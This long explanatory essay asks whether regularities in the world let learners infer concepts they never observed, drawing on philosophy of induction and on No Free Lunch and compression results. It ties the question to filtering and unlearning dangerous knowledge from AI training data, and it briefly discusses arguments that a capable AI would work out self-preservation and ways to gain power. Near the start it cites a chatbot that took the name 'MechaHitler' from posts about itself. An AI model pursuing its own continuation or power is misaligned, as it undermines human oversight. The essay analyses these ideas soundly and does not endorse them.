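# Do regularities in the world make learners generalise to concepts they have never observed?

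## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A learner generalises when it uses what it has observed to form expectations about what it has not. The learner may be a person, an animal or a computer program that learns from data. Most generalisation is modest, as when a child who has seen a dozen robins knows what to expect from the next one. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have also asked whether learners can generalise to concepts they have never seen an example or description of. Some writers hold that the world is orderly enough for such inferences to succeed quite often. A few also hold that a capable learner will make them whether or not anyone wants it to. That matters to AI developers who hope to keep a system ignorant of a dangerous subject by leaving that subject out of its training data.

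Someone who knows twenty metals and hears that chemists have isolated a new one will expect it to conduct electricity, and will expect every pure sample of it to melt at the same temperature. She would have to melt some to find out what that temperature is, because nothing she knows about iron or tin settles it. She has learned two beliefs from the twenty metals. One is that metals conduct. The other is more abstract: melting point stays the same from one sample of a substance to the next, while shape and price can vary. Philosophers use the term "overhypothesis" for a learned belief of this second kind, which is about what categories in general are like.

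### The argument in steps

A regularity is a pattern in the environment that lets a learner predict some parts of it from others.

1. The world is full of regularities, and many of them hold across very different subjects.
2. A learner that has to do well at many tasks does better the more of these regularities it absorbs, so experience or training rewards it for absorbing them.
3. The regularities do not stop at the edge of what the learner has met. They also limit what the things beyond that edge can be like.
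4. The learner therefore has expectations about concepts it has never observed, and many of these expectations are right.

The weak claim is only that regularities make inference to unobserved concepts possible and often successful. The strong claim is that nobody can easily keep a capable learner in a regular world from making such inferences. This also requires that the learner encounter the regularities in so many places that it can work out a missing concept from the remaining evidence. For some concepts this is very plausible. Suppose a teacher removes the number twelve from every arithmetic book. The pupil can still count to eleven and add one, and the teacher could stop her only by damaging her grasp of counting itself. It is not plausible for other things, such as a stranger's birthday. If the teacher destroyed every record and memory of the date, the pupil could not work it out.

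Step 2 has some mathematical support. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved that any agent (a system that acts in pursuit of goals) able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer can extract this model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. To perform better or reach more complex goals, an agent needs a more accurate model. The argument needs more than this theorem, which assumes that the agent already generalises and concerns only the environment in which it acts. Step 3 addresses whether such a model contains anything about concepts the agent has never met, and it faces David Hume's problem that logic does not guarantee that what we have not observed resembles what we have.

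### Who claims how much

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strong claim in *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the proposal that people should stop writing about how an AI might seize power so that future systems trained on internet text do not pick up the idea. They write that an AI smart enough to be dangerous is smart enough to work out that "resources are useful" and that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", even if no training text states either. The second quotation means that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. They think silence would have effectively no impact on the danger from superintelligence. Commenters on AI forums have said much the same of any system that keeps reasoning and learning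 after its release.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer no experiment to support this claim, which applies only above a threshold of ability that they do not measure. They do mention a case in which text seems to have steered a weaker system. Version 3 of Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler", and by their account version 4 read the posts about the episode and called itself the same. But in this case a system took up a description of itself, and we can't tell whether it could have formed the concept without the posts. The case is therefore not evidence for or against the strong claim.

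A much stronger claim, also circulated on forums, is that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. The essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* quotes this claim and objects that endlessly many possible universes fit three such frames. Even the shifting patterns on the apple do not reveal a three-dimensional world to a viewer that has yet to learn how light interacts with objects. The objection seems right about what the superintelligence would be justified in believing. It is weaker against the literal wording, because listing general relativity as one candidate is much easier than having grounds to choose it.

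Yudkowsky described limits on what a mind can infer in an older essay, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, from *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (often called the Sequences). A pebble from a beach seems to him to imply the laws of physics, and from those laws a good enough reasoner could see that planets form and could guess that the pebble came from one. The crystals inside it formed under gravity, so they carry some information about the planet's mass. But the pebble does not imply the Earth's continents, countries or politics, since other planets would produce the same pebble. A physical connection also doesn't guarantee usable information. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon with an acceleration of about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails, because quantum uncertainty and heat drown the effect.

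Fabien Roger (2024) makes a qualified version of the claim in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. (An LLM, or large language model, is a program trained to predict text, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) He sorts information by how hard it would be for an AI to rediscover. He thinks virology and most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it, would be very hard to rediscover from scratch. He thinks an AI could probably rediscover common classes of software vulnerability, or ways for an AI to gain power, given enough time to think. He expects AIs to be able to rediscover more as they become more capable, and he does not expect removing information to work against radically superintelligent ones.

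Roger agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the far end of the scale but disagrees with them about the systems that come before it. His division also fits the pebble. General rules let a learner work out whatever follows from them, but they help little with what chance or history decided. Much of virology is probably of the second kind, since people learned it through laboratory experiments and the details of a virus are accidents of its evolution. Roger and his co-author Aghyad Deeb relied on a lack of regularity when they built tests of whether a model had really lost certain facts. They needed facts that could not be inferred from one another, so one of their sets paired random names with random years of birth, where studying some pairs does not help a learner predict the next.

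### Degrees of novelty

A successful inference proves more when its object is newer to the learner. Another robin is a new instance of a familiar concept, and nobody in this debate doubts that learners can handle it. To someone who knows horses and stripes but has never seen or heard of a zebra, a striped horse is a new combination, meaning an unobserved concept that joins known ones.

A definable concept is one that a learner has not yet defined but could define using concepts she already has. For example, a pupil who can divide has all she needs to define prime numbers, the numbers above one that can be divided evenly only by one and themselves, even if she never does so. A new primitive is a concept that the learner's existing concepts do not suffice to define. Zero may be an example for a shepherd who only counts sheep, because he has no number for an empty field. But a shepherd who can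 subtract can ask what is left when he takes three from three, and zero then looks definable, provided he is willing to call the answer a number. The same concept can evidently be a new primitive for one learner and definable for another.

A computer that can run any program can define any concept a program can express, so arguably new primitives hardly exist for it. But something still has to lead it to "prime" among the endlessly many definitions it could write down, most of them useless. In any case, the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares give are not primitives. Both combine concepts that are common in ordinary text (goals, means, being out of action), so an AI could get them right and we would learn nothing about its chances with a concept like zero.

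A concept can also be missing from one sense or medium but present in another. A person blind from birth has never seen red, but she has heard people talk about it and may well know that it is closer to orange than to green. Similarly, a language model trained only on text has had descriptions of most of the visible world but no images of it. Red is not an unobserved concept for these learners, as this report uses the term, because it has been described to them. Their success shows how much can be learned from descriptions.

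### Bias, priors and short descriptions

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits its data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example of why every learner needs one. Some rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. What does 0 give? It feels natural to answer 0, on the rule that every number gives itself. But take the rule

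x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

in an arithmetic that goes back to 0 after 18, much as a clock starts again after twelve. It fits all three observations and gives 9. The data cannot break the tie, so whatever breaks it comes from the learner.

An inductive bias can be written as a prior, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data in question. A uniform prior, which gives every possible rule the same probability, makes learning impossible. Ebtekar and colleagues show that with this prior, each of the nineteen possible answers for 0 still has a probability of one in nineteen after the three observations, and the No Free Lunch theorems extend the point to learning in general. Step 2 of the argument therefore assumes a learner whose prior already favours some patterns. If the world does not have those patterns, more data may not help.

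A popular candidate for the right lean is a preference for short descriptions. Here are two strings of thirty-two digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000111010110010011111000101

The instruction "write 01 sixteen times" reproduces the first string and is slightly shorter than it. The instruction "write 01 500,000 times" is the same length but produces a million digits. Data like these are compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the data can reproduce them. The second string looks like a record of thirty-two coin tosses, and there seems to be no better way to pass it on than to copy it out. A million real tosses would almost certainly need a description about a million digits long. The pattern that makes the first string compressible also makes it predictable. If the pattern continues, a reader who has grasped it can work out digits she has never been shown,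 whereas someone predicting the next coin toss will be right half the time.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. That length depends on what the machine running the program already contains. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*, which can be sent in full, as a smaller compressed file if the recipient has the software to unpack it, or as a one-line command that downloads it. For someone who has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. What is simple for a learner therefore depends on what it has already stored, and so does what it will expect if it prefers short descriptions.

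Forum discussions often give a different reason for step 1, that the universe has low entropy. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many arrangements of the fine detail would look the same from outside. A low-entropy world is in a much more ordered state than most of those it could be in. Whether a world has low entropy is a separate question from whether data about it can be compressed. Gas spread evenly through a box has high entropy, yet a single number predicts the reading of every thermometer in the box.

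An input is out-of-distribution if it differs systematically from those the learner trained on. Night-time photographs of robins are out-of-distribution for a program that has trained only on daytime ones, even though it already has the concept "robin". A program may therefore pass an out-of-distribution test without going beyond the concepts in its training data.

### Three questions for the evidence

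Suppose the twenty metals were all solid at room temperature and the learner expects the next one to be solid too, but it is mercury. The learner has generalised to a false conclusion. If we asked only whether learners form expectations about things they have not met, we would count this as a success. We therefore need to check separately whether the learner generalised to something that was really new to it and whether its conclusion was true.

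It also has to establish whether anyone could have prevented the inference, and what else the learner would have lost. Hiding the new metal would not have stopped her from expecting it to conduct. Her teachers would have had to hide the conductivity of the other twenty as well, and she would then have known little about metals. Roger sees a similar trade-off in filtering training data, where a filter strict enough to stop a large model from inferring the forbidden facts may also make it worse at neighbouring tasks that its developers care about. An experiment can support the weak claim even if nobody tried to prevent the inference, but supporting the strong claim requires cases in which somebody tried and failed.

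## Philosophical arguments on whether past regularity supports inference to new concepts

Step 3 of the argument assumes that regularities continue beyond what a learner has met. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume asked what reason anyone has to believe this. Bread has nourished us before, so we expect a new loaf that looks and feels the same to nourish us too. This does not follow logically, because we can imagine without contradiction a similar loaf that does not nourish, just as Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. The only other support would be an argument from experience, for example that similar expectations have come true in the past. But that argument is "going in a circle", as Hume puts it, because it assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Even a perfectly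 regular past would not help, because we could still doubt that the regularity will continue.

Hume's target is the justification of these inferences. He doesn't deny that people make them, and he thinks only "a fool or madman" would reject the authority of experience. A child who has burned her hand on one candle keeps it away from others. If she did this because of an argument, it would have to be one that an infant could follow, and no philosopher has been able to produce it. Hume concludes that something other than reasoning moves her. So he agrees that learners generalise, and his argument is compatible with their being right nearly all the time. If the world stays regular, the child will be right about candles whether or not she can justify her belief. What she can't have is a guarantee. (Gerhard Schurz has since argued that mathematics offers a way round the circle, and his argument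 belongs with the mathematical results in the next section.)

Hume also writes that Adam, with perfect reason but no experience, could not have told from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him. If Adam had once choked on milk, he would have been better placed, since he could have noticed that water is also a liquid. But he would have needed to know that this was the similarity that mattered. Hume points out that eggs look as alike as anything does, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

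### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that this difficulty remains even if we grant that the future will resemble the past. Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to anything that is green and examined before some future moment, say midnight at the end of 2030, or blue and not examined before then.

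All the emeralds examined so far are green, and someone examined each of them before the end of 2030. They are therefore all grue as well. "All emeralds so far have been green, so the next will be" and "all emeralds so far have been grue, so the next will be" have the same form and rest on the same stones. But they disagree about an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031. On the first prediction it is green, and on the second it is blue. (No emerald has to change colour for the second prediction to be right. The blue ones would have been blue in the ground all along.)

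Goodman argues that the definition of "grue" has to mention a date only if one starts with "green" and "blue", so the date does not show that "grue" is artificial. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone examines before the end of 2030 and to green things that no one examines before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before the end of 2030, and otherwise bleen", so for her the definition of "green" would mention a date. Simplicity depends on a language in the same way, as the *Hamlet* example suggested.

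The emeralds are perfectly regular under either description, so the choice of predicates, rather than the regularity, determines which prediction to make. Ebtekar and colleagues posed the same problem with numbers, where a cubic rule fitted the data as well as the obvious one did. Goodman's version concerns only the next emerald, which is a new instance of a familiar concept, and inferences to more novel things can't be any safer. His example also shows that being definable means little for a concept, since anyone who knows "green", "blue" and the calendar can define "grue" but has no reason to use it.

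Goodman's solution was to look at the record of past predictions. A predicate is more entrenched the more often people have used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, to predict unobserved cases from observed ones. If two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, we should reject the one whose predicates are much less entrenched. People have often made predictions with "green" and almost never with "grue", so we should reject the hypothesis that uses "grue".

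On its own, this rule would count against every new concept, since a new word has no record. Goodman therefore let new predicates inherit entrenchment from more general ones. For example, suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds only red marbles in one, only white in another, and so on. She comes to believe that every bag in the stack holds marbles of a single colour, which is an overhypothesis. When she draws one yellow marble from an unopened bag, she expects the rest to be yellow. The predicate "marble in the new bag" has no history, so it inherits its entrenchment from "bag in this stack", which has one. The belief about melting points in the previous section works in the same way, and psychologists have tested whether infants reason like this.

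Of Goodman's ideas, the overhypothesis comes closest to addressing concepts nobody has observed. It gives the learner a limited expectation about a category before she has seen any member of it. If each bag she has opened held marbles of a single colour, she can expect the marbles in a new bag to match, but she can't know their colour until she draws one. She also has to recognise the new category as another of a familiar type. The problem of choosing predicates recurs for generalisations about bags, since bags that were uniform in colour until now were also uniform in grueness.

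Goodman thought that categories become the right ones through entrenchment, rather than being entrenched because they were already right. But a community that had always spoken of grue would have as good a predictive record as ours up to the end of 2030. So entrenchment may describe how people choose between predictions, but it doesn't explain why their choices should succeed.

### Similarity and natural kinds

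In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) held that nothing is more basic to thought than our sense of similarity, by which we sort things into kinds, and that some of it must be innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. "Without some such prior spacing of qualities," Quine wrote, "we could never acquire a habit", because every stimulus would be equally like every other. This innate sense of similarity is an inductive bias. Quine thought it fits the world well enough to be useful presumably because of natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity misled them about food and predators left fewer descendants.

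Quine's explanation is circular in the way Hume described, because the theory of evolution itself rests on induction, but Quine was content to use one part of science to explain the success of another. The explanation is also limited, because natural selection could act only on encounters our ancestors actually had. An ancestor who grouped fruit by grueness would have eaten the same fruit as one who grouped it by greenness, so her diet could not have put her at a disadvantage. An eye that detects green may be easier to grow than one that also tracks the date. That would explain why we have the first kind of eye, but it wouldn't show that emeralds in 2031 will be green.

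Selection also gave us no sense of which electrons or galaxies are alike, since no ancestor's survival depended on it. Quine accepted that our inborn sense of similarity is only a starting point and that science replaces much of it. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Quine's argument therefore supports inferences to new instances, and perhaps to new combinations of features that we can see and touch. It gives much less support to inferences about the concepts of a developed science, because there we often have to give up our first impressions of similarity.

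The philosopher Richard Boyd put more weight on the structure of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a group whose boundaries follow divisions in nature and do not depend on what people want or do. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) uses a difficulty in John Locke's view to explain why prediction needs such groups. Locke held that people draw the boundaries between kinds of substance more or less as they please. Suppose every sample tested so far from one such kind has dissolved in acid because of its microscopic structure. If the kind's boundary is arbitrary, we have no reason to think that the untested samples share that structure. We therefore have no reason to predict that they will dissolve, or even, Boyd adds, to guess it.

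For Boyd, a kind can be a cluster of properties that usually occur together because causes hold them together, so its members need not all share an essential property. Robins share a song, a build and a way of nesting, but a robin that lacks one of these is still a robin. Common descent and interbreeding keep the cluster together, so someone who hears the song can predict the nest. Ian Hacking, to whom Boyd was replying, objected that people rather than nature put things into such families. Hacking also thought kinds of person are a special case, because people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them. Boyd answers that if a kind is at all useful for prediction or explanation, the world's causal structure determines which properties belong to it, and we have to find out what they are.

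This gives a reason to prefer green to grue. As far as anyone knows, being dug up after a certain midnight cannot make an emerald blue, so no cause unites the class of grue things. But we know what causes colour only through earlier inductions, and Hume would ask what justifies those.

Boyd's account also helps with new combinations of properties. Someone who knows horses, stripes and wings can define a striped horse and a winged horse equally easily, but only one resembles anything alive. She can't tell which from a list of familiar properties. If she knows how bodies develop, she has some grounds for doubting the winged horse, since no known vertebrate has both four legs and a pair of wings. So a learner who understands why properties cluster can make better guesses about clusters she hasn't seen. Boyd thinks scientists reach this understanding with the help of earlier theories that were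 approximately true. A learner whose theories are badly wrong will get much less help from the existence of natural kinds.

### One regularity or many

Hume wrote as if every inference from experience rested on a single supposition, that the future will conform to the past. John Stuart Mill later made the uniformity of nature the ultimate premise of all induction. Elliott Sober, in *Reconstructing the Past* (1988), objects that there may be no such common premise. Even if every inference from a sample needs some assumption about the world outside the sample, different inferences may need different assumptions, just as every child has a mother but not all children have the same mother.

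A useful uniformity principle is hard to state. The claim that nature is uniform in every respect is false, as the eggs show. The weaker claim that nature is uniform in some respects is true, but a learner can't use it to predict what comes next without knowing which respects. Goodman's example adds a further difficulty, because a world in which the emeralds of 2031 are blue is uniform with respect to grueness.

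John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences with the same form. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The first is strong and the second is very weak, though no rule of logic distinguishes them. The difference is that bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally agree in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. According to Norton, facts like these justify inductions, and each fact justifies only inductions in its own area.

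Our knowledge that samples of an element agree in their properties comes from other inductions, which rest on further facts. Norton accepts this but argues that it is less troubling than Hume's circle, because each step is an ordinary piece of science that we can examine separately, and no general rule has to be used to justify itself. This may not be enough, since a critic can say that the reasoning is still circular and the circle is only too large to see all at once. But Norton's comparison of bismuth and wax doesn't depend on whether he has answered Hume.

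If Sober and Norton are right, "the world is regular" is shorthand for a very large number of separate facts, and on its own it gives no reason to expect anything in particular. Anyone who uses it to support step 3 has to name a fact that covers the missing concept and show that the learner could have learned that fact elsewhere. There is such a fact for the missing number twelve, the rule that each number is one more than the last, but there is none for the stranger's birthday.

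Some local facts support a wide range of inferences. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern in his table of the elements to predict a missing element below silicon, with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density about 5.5 times that of water. Clemens Winkler isolated the element, germanium, fifteen years later, and the modern values are about 72.6 and 5.3. In the terms used here, the missing element was a definable concept, and Mendeleev both formed the concept and made accurate predictions about it. Later in life he also predicted elements lighter than hydrogen, which do not exist. The learner and the world were the same in both cases, but no fact about the elements supported the later prediction.

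This leaves the weak claim plausible, because local facts support many inferences to unobserved concepts. The strong claim then depends on how many of the inferences in a given field such facts support. It may hold for arithmetic and, as Roger suspected, fail for virology.

### Where the probabilities come from

Another response to Hume is to argue that some prior probabilities are more rational than others. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Michael Huemer imagines a newly discovered process that produces either A or B every time it runs. Nobody knows anything else about it. It has produced A on each of the first *i* runs, and we want the probability that it will produce A on the next run.

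The principle of indifference gives two alternatives equal probability if we have no reason to favour either. We could apply it to whole sequences of As and Bs. After two As, the only possible sequences of three are AAA and AAB, which are equally probable, so the chance of another A is one half. After fifty As it is still one half, because this is another uniform prior that makes learning impossible. It matches Hume's sceptical view that past results don't support predictions about new ones.

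We could instead suppose that the process has some objective chance *c* of producing A, and treat every value of *c* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Then

P(A next, given *i* As so far) = ∫₀¹ *c*^(*i*+1) d*c* ÷ ∫₀¹ *c*^*i* d*c* = (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2).

The formula gives 75 per cent after two As and 99 per cent after ninety-eight. It is called the rule of succession and goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace.

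Both calculations use the principle of indifference, so we need a reason to prefer one. Huemer proposes applying the principle to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. In his example, someone draws a marble from a bag that may contain red, blue and green ones, and makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, so we should give each colour a probability of one third, rather than give "on" and "off" a half each. The lamp is then on with probability one third. Similarly, the chance of A explains the run of As, so we should spread our probability evenly over the possible values of that chance.

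Huemer acknowledges that this works only if laws of nature govern events. Some philosophers, following Hume, think that a law is just a summary of what happens. On their view the particular events come first, so Huemer's own principle would lead to the sceptic's prior. He counts this as a reason to reject their view of laws. That is unlikely to persuade a sceptic, since it assumes that induction is reasonable.

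The calculation also assumes uniformity, since the term *c*^*i* is correct only if the chance of A is the same on every run. Someone who worries that the course of nature may change won't accept this, and Norton could describe it as one more local fact. Huemer also limits himself to ordinary predicates, which excludes "grue". He therefore defends inference to a new instance, by a learner who already has the concepts A and B and knows that nothing else can happen.

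Huemer considers explanations nobody has thought of. Chemists might spread their probabilities evenly over the ways atoms could be arranged, and then discover that atoms have parts. Huemer suggests that they should adopt the probabilities they would have assigned if they had known about the parts from the start. Ordinary updating on evidence can't do this, because it only moves probability between hypotheses already under consideration. His solution applies once learners have a new concept and doesn't explain how they get one.

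In *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, Pruss (2026) raises a related difficulty for priors that favour short descriptions. Such a prior expects ravens to be the same colour, because "all black" is much shorter than a list of which ravens are black and which are white. Pruss agrees that this is attractive, but objects that what the prior favours depends on the language used. In a language that had short words only for fairies, fairies would be the most probable explanation of everything. Ideally, the language's words would match nature's own divisions, but we don't have such a language, and discovering those divisions is one of the main purposes of inquiry. If rational priors had to reflect them, we would need to know much of what science aims to discover before we began.

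The difficulty is greatest when a science changes its basic concepts. Pruss notes that the old language may have no way to express the new theory, or only a clumsy one that makes it seem less plausible than it is. Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, the substance that chemists of his time thought burning things gave off. He could pick out the gas in his own language, but only by referring to something that does not exist. A patient learner might therefore still reach a concept that its language can define only clumsily, but it cannot assign even a small probability to a new primitive that the language cannot describe at all.

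Pruss suggests using a language that suits human beings as communicators. He offers two reasons to expect this to lead to truth: human nature may require some trust in itself, and a good God who loves truth may have created us. Readers who accept neither reason could appeal to natural selection, as Quine does, but as we saw, it gives little support for inferences about things our ancestors didn't have to deal with.

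### Whether a learner can acquire a concept it cannot express

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that no amount of experience can teach a learner a new primitive concept. He thought that we learn a concept by forming a hypothesis about which things fall under it and then testing that hypothesis. Suppose a teacher rewards a pupil for choosing cards that are green or square, without telling her the rule. To learn the rule, she has to test the hypothesis that the right cards are green or square. She can't test this hypothesis unless she can already think it, so she must have been able to express the concept before she learned the rule. Fodor concluded that learning never lets anyone think thoughts they were previously unable to think. He accepted that any concept we can't build from others must therefore be innate. He also believed that very few everyday concepts have definitions,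 so on his view a great many are innate and experience only triggers them.

Fodor's argument allows learners to acquire new combinations and definable concepts. A pupil who has the concepts "horse" and "striped" already has what Fodor requires for learning "striped horse". But if Fodor is right, regularities in the world cannot make learners generalise to new primitive concepts, which cannot be built from concepts they already have. Someone who claims that they can could reply only that the learner had the primitive concept all along, which would mean it was not new.

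Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, rejects Fodor's first premise. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she argues that learning can also work by what she calls bootstrapping, and her main example is counting. On her account, young children can keep track of up to three or four objects exactly and have a rough sense of larger quantities, but neither ability lets them think of exactly seven things. They learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what most of the words mean. Then, over many months, they work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At some point they notice that each next word in the list goes with a collection that has one more thing in it, which gives a meaning to every word in the list, including "seven". Because children learn the words before their meanings, they never have to state the hypothesis about seven in their old concepts.

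Fodor's defenders reply that the child can't notice this pattern unless she can already think something like "one more" about any number, which is the concept she was supposed to be acquiring. In *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap*, Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield (2006) add an objection similar to Goodman's. What the child has observed about the first few number words also fits a number system that eventually loops back to the beginning, as the hours do on a clock, so she needs some reason to prefer the list that goes on for ever.

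Carey can answer the first objection by saying that a symbol gets part of its meaning from its place among other symbols, so a child can use "seven" correctly in the counting list before fully understanding it. This reply seems plausible, and it is enough to cast doubt on Fodor's premise. It doesn't answer the second objection, because the child still needs a bias towards the right continuation. Experiments on children's number concepts provide evidence on whether Carey's account of the stages is correct.

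Adults recite the number list in front of a child learning to count and use "seven" to talk about spoons and stairs, so she does not have to infer a concept that others have kept from her. Without them, she would encounter the same regularities in the world, but Carey's account gives no reason to think she would arrive at seven by herself. Somebody must once have counted without a list to copy, but reaching that point may have taken many people and a very long time.

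## Mathematical results on learning without assumptions

Several arguments in the previous section led to the conclusion that a learner needs some bias that her observations can't supply. The No Free Lunch theorems are mathematical versions of this conclusion, and the proof of the simplest one uses only counting.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a rule gives each of *n* inputs one of *k* possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for *m* of the inputs. Each of the other *n* − *m* inputs could have any of the *k* outputs, so *k*^(*n*−*m*) rules fit her observations. If we fix the output of one unseen input, the other *n* − *m* − 1 unseen inputs can still have any output, so *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of those rules remain. This number is the same whichever output we choose, so the rules that fit her observations divide equally among the possible outputs for that input.

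In Ebtekar and colleagues' example with nineteen inputs and nineteen possible outputs, the learner has seen the outputs for three inputs. This leaves 19¹⁶ possible rules, or about 288 quintillion. For the unseen input 0, each of the nineteen possible answers is given by 19¹⁵ of these rules (about 15 quintillion). A cleverer analysis of the data can't help, because all the remaining rules produce the same three observations, so any method that uses only those observations must respond in the same way whichever rule is true.

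If she considers only a small family of rules, her observations can single out one answer, but that answer depends on which family she chooses. There are 361 straight-line rules in this arithmetic, of the form *ax* + *b*, and only one fits the three observations. There are 130,321 rules that use powers up to *x*³. Nineteen of those fit, one for each possible answer at 0, so within this larger family the observations don't determine the answer. Statistical learning theory recommends small families because a rule from a small family is less likely to fit by luck. But Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a family of 361 rules that all begin *x*³ − 4*x*², and the only one that fits is the odd cubic rule that gives 9. They deliberately chose this family to contain that rule. Still, it is the same size as the family of straight lines, and the theory takes only size into account, so it gives no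 reason to prefer the straight lines.

Preferring low powers of *x* isn't a safe general policy either. A learner who considered only straight lines would do very badly on "round down to the nearest ten", even though that rule is easy to state.

These results all concern a new input to a rule whose possible outputs the learner already knows. A learner who has never observed a concept may not even know the possible answers, so she can only be worse off.

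### Why past problems don't supply the missing bias

She might say that straight lines have worked well for her on earlier problems. Quine's appeal to natural selection is a similar answer, but it relies on our ancestors' problems instead of our own. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies here too.

Suppose she faces a series of *N* problems and has learned the complete rule for each of the first *m*. If every possible rule is numbered, the series is itself a rule that maps each problem's number to the number of the rule that solves it. She knows the first *m* values of this rule and wants the next one, so she is back in the original situation. The series can continue in *k*^((*N*−*m*)*n*) ways, and each possible rule solves the next problem in exactly *k*^((*N*−*m*−1)*n*) of them. If she starts with no bias about series of problems, she can infer nothing about the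 next problem from a thousand successes with straight lines.

Their toy model of evolution works the same way. Each creature in an enormous population is born with a fixed rule that turns each of the nineteen numbers into one of the nineteen, possibly the same one. Every day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its rule returns that number. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all rules in equal proportions, one creature in 6,859 is still alive after the third day. Every survivor has a perfect record, but when the fourth day brings a new number, only one in nineteen gets it right, the rate we would expect from guessing.

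Real populations presumably didn't start out like this. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules in the primordial soup could form simple computing machines, so functions a small circuit can compute were common from the beginning. Selection could then favour creatures whose rules also worked on later days. Quine may be right that evolution fitted our sense of similarity to the world, but only if some patterns were already more common than others in the variation it worked on.

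### Whether real data are random

In David Wolpert's 1996 version of the No Free Lunch theorem, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right on average over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes. The standard reply is that the theorem averages over worlds unlike ours. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all of those ways of sorting are patternless. If we produce a string of bits by tossing a coin, the chance that some program at least *k* bits shorter than the string will output it is at most 2^(1−*k*), because there are so few short programs. For a saving of twenty bits, that chance is less than one in 500,000.

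Nobody can prove that a large piece of data has high Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program for it might always have escaped notice. But anyone can show that the complexity is low by producing a short description. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to do this for the labels in real datasets, such as the word "frog" attached to a photograph. Their bound is

*K*(*Y*|*X*)/*n* ≤ CE/ln 2 + (*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + *c*)/*n*.

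Here *X* is the inputs, *Y* is their labels and *n* is the number of examples. *K*(*Y*|*X*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the labels from the inputs, so the left side is the number of bits per label. The classifier *p* gives each possible label a probability, and *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program for *p*. CE, the cross-entropy, is the average over the examples of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that *p* assigns to the correct label. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The small constant *c* depends on the programming language.

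With ten categories, listing the labels one by one takes about 3.3 bits per label. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent reduces this to about 0.15 bits per label, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. The classifier has to be described only once, so its description adds fewer bits per label as the dataset grows. If the labels were random, no classifier of limited size could do noticeably better than chance on a large enough dataset.

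Goldblum and colleagues compressed networks that they had trained on several public tables of data and on two well-known collections of small photographs. They then added up the bits for the network, its remaining errors and the decompression software. For both photograph collections and most of the tables, the total was far below the cost of listing the labels. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were random. This is perhaps not very surprising, because people seldom collect a dataset unless they expect the labels to have something to do with the inputs. The result is good evidence that the problems people set for learners contain regularities, and weaker evidence about the world at large. (Physicists have offered reasons why natural data might be simple, which the next section takes up.)

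A short description also helps with prediction. If a learner gives each hypothesis *h* a prior that halves with every extra bit of its description, then with probability at least 1 − δ

*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + √[(*K*ₚ(*h*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*],

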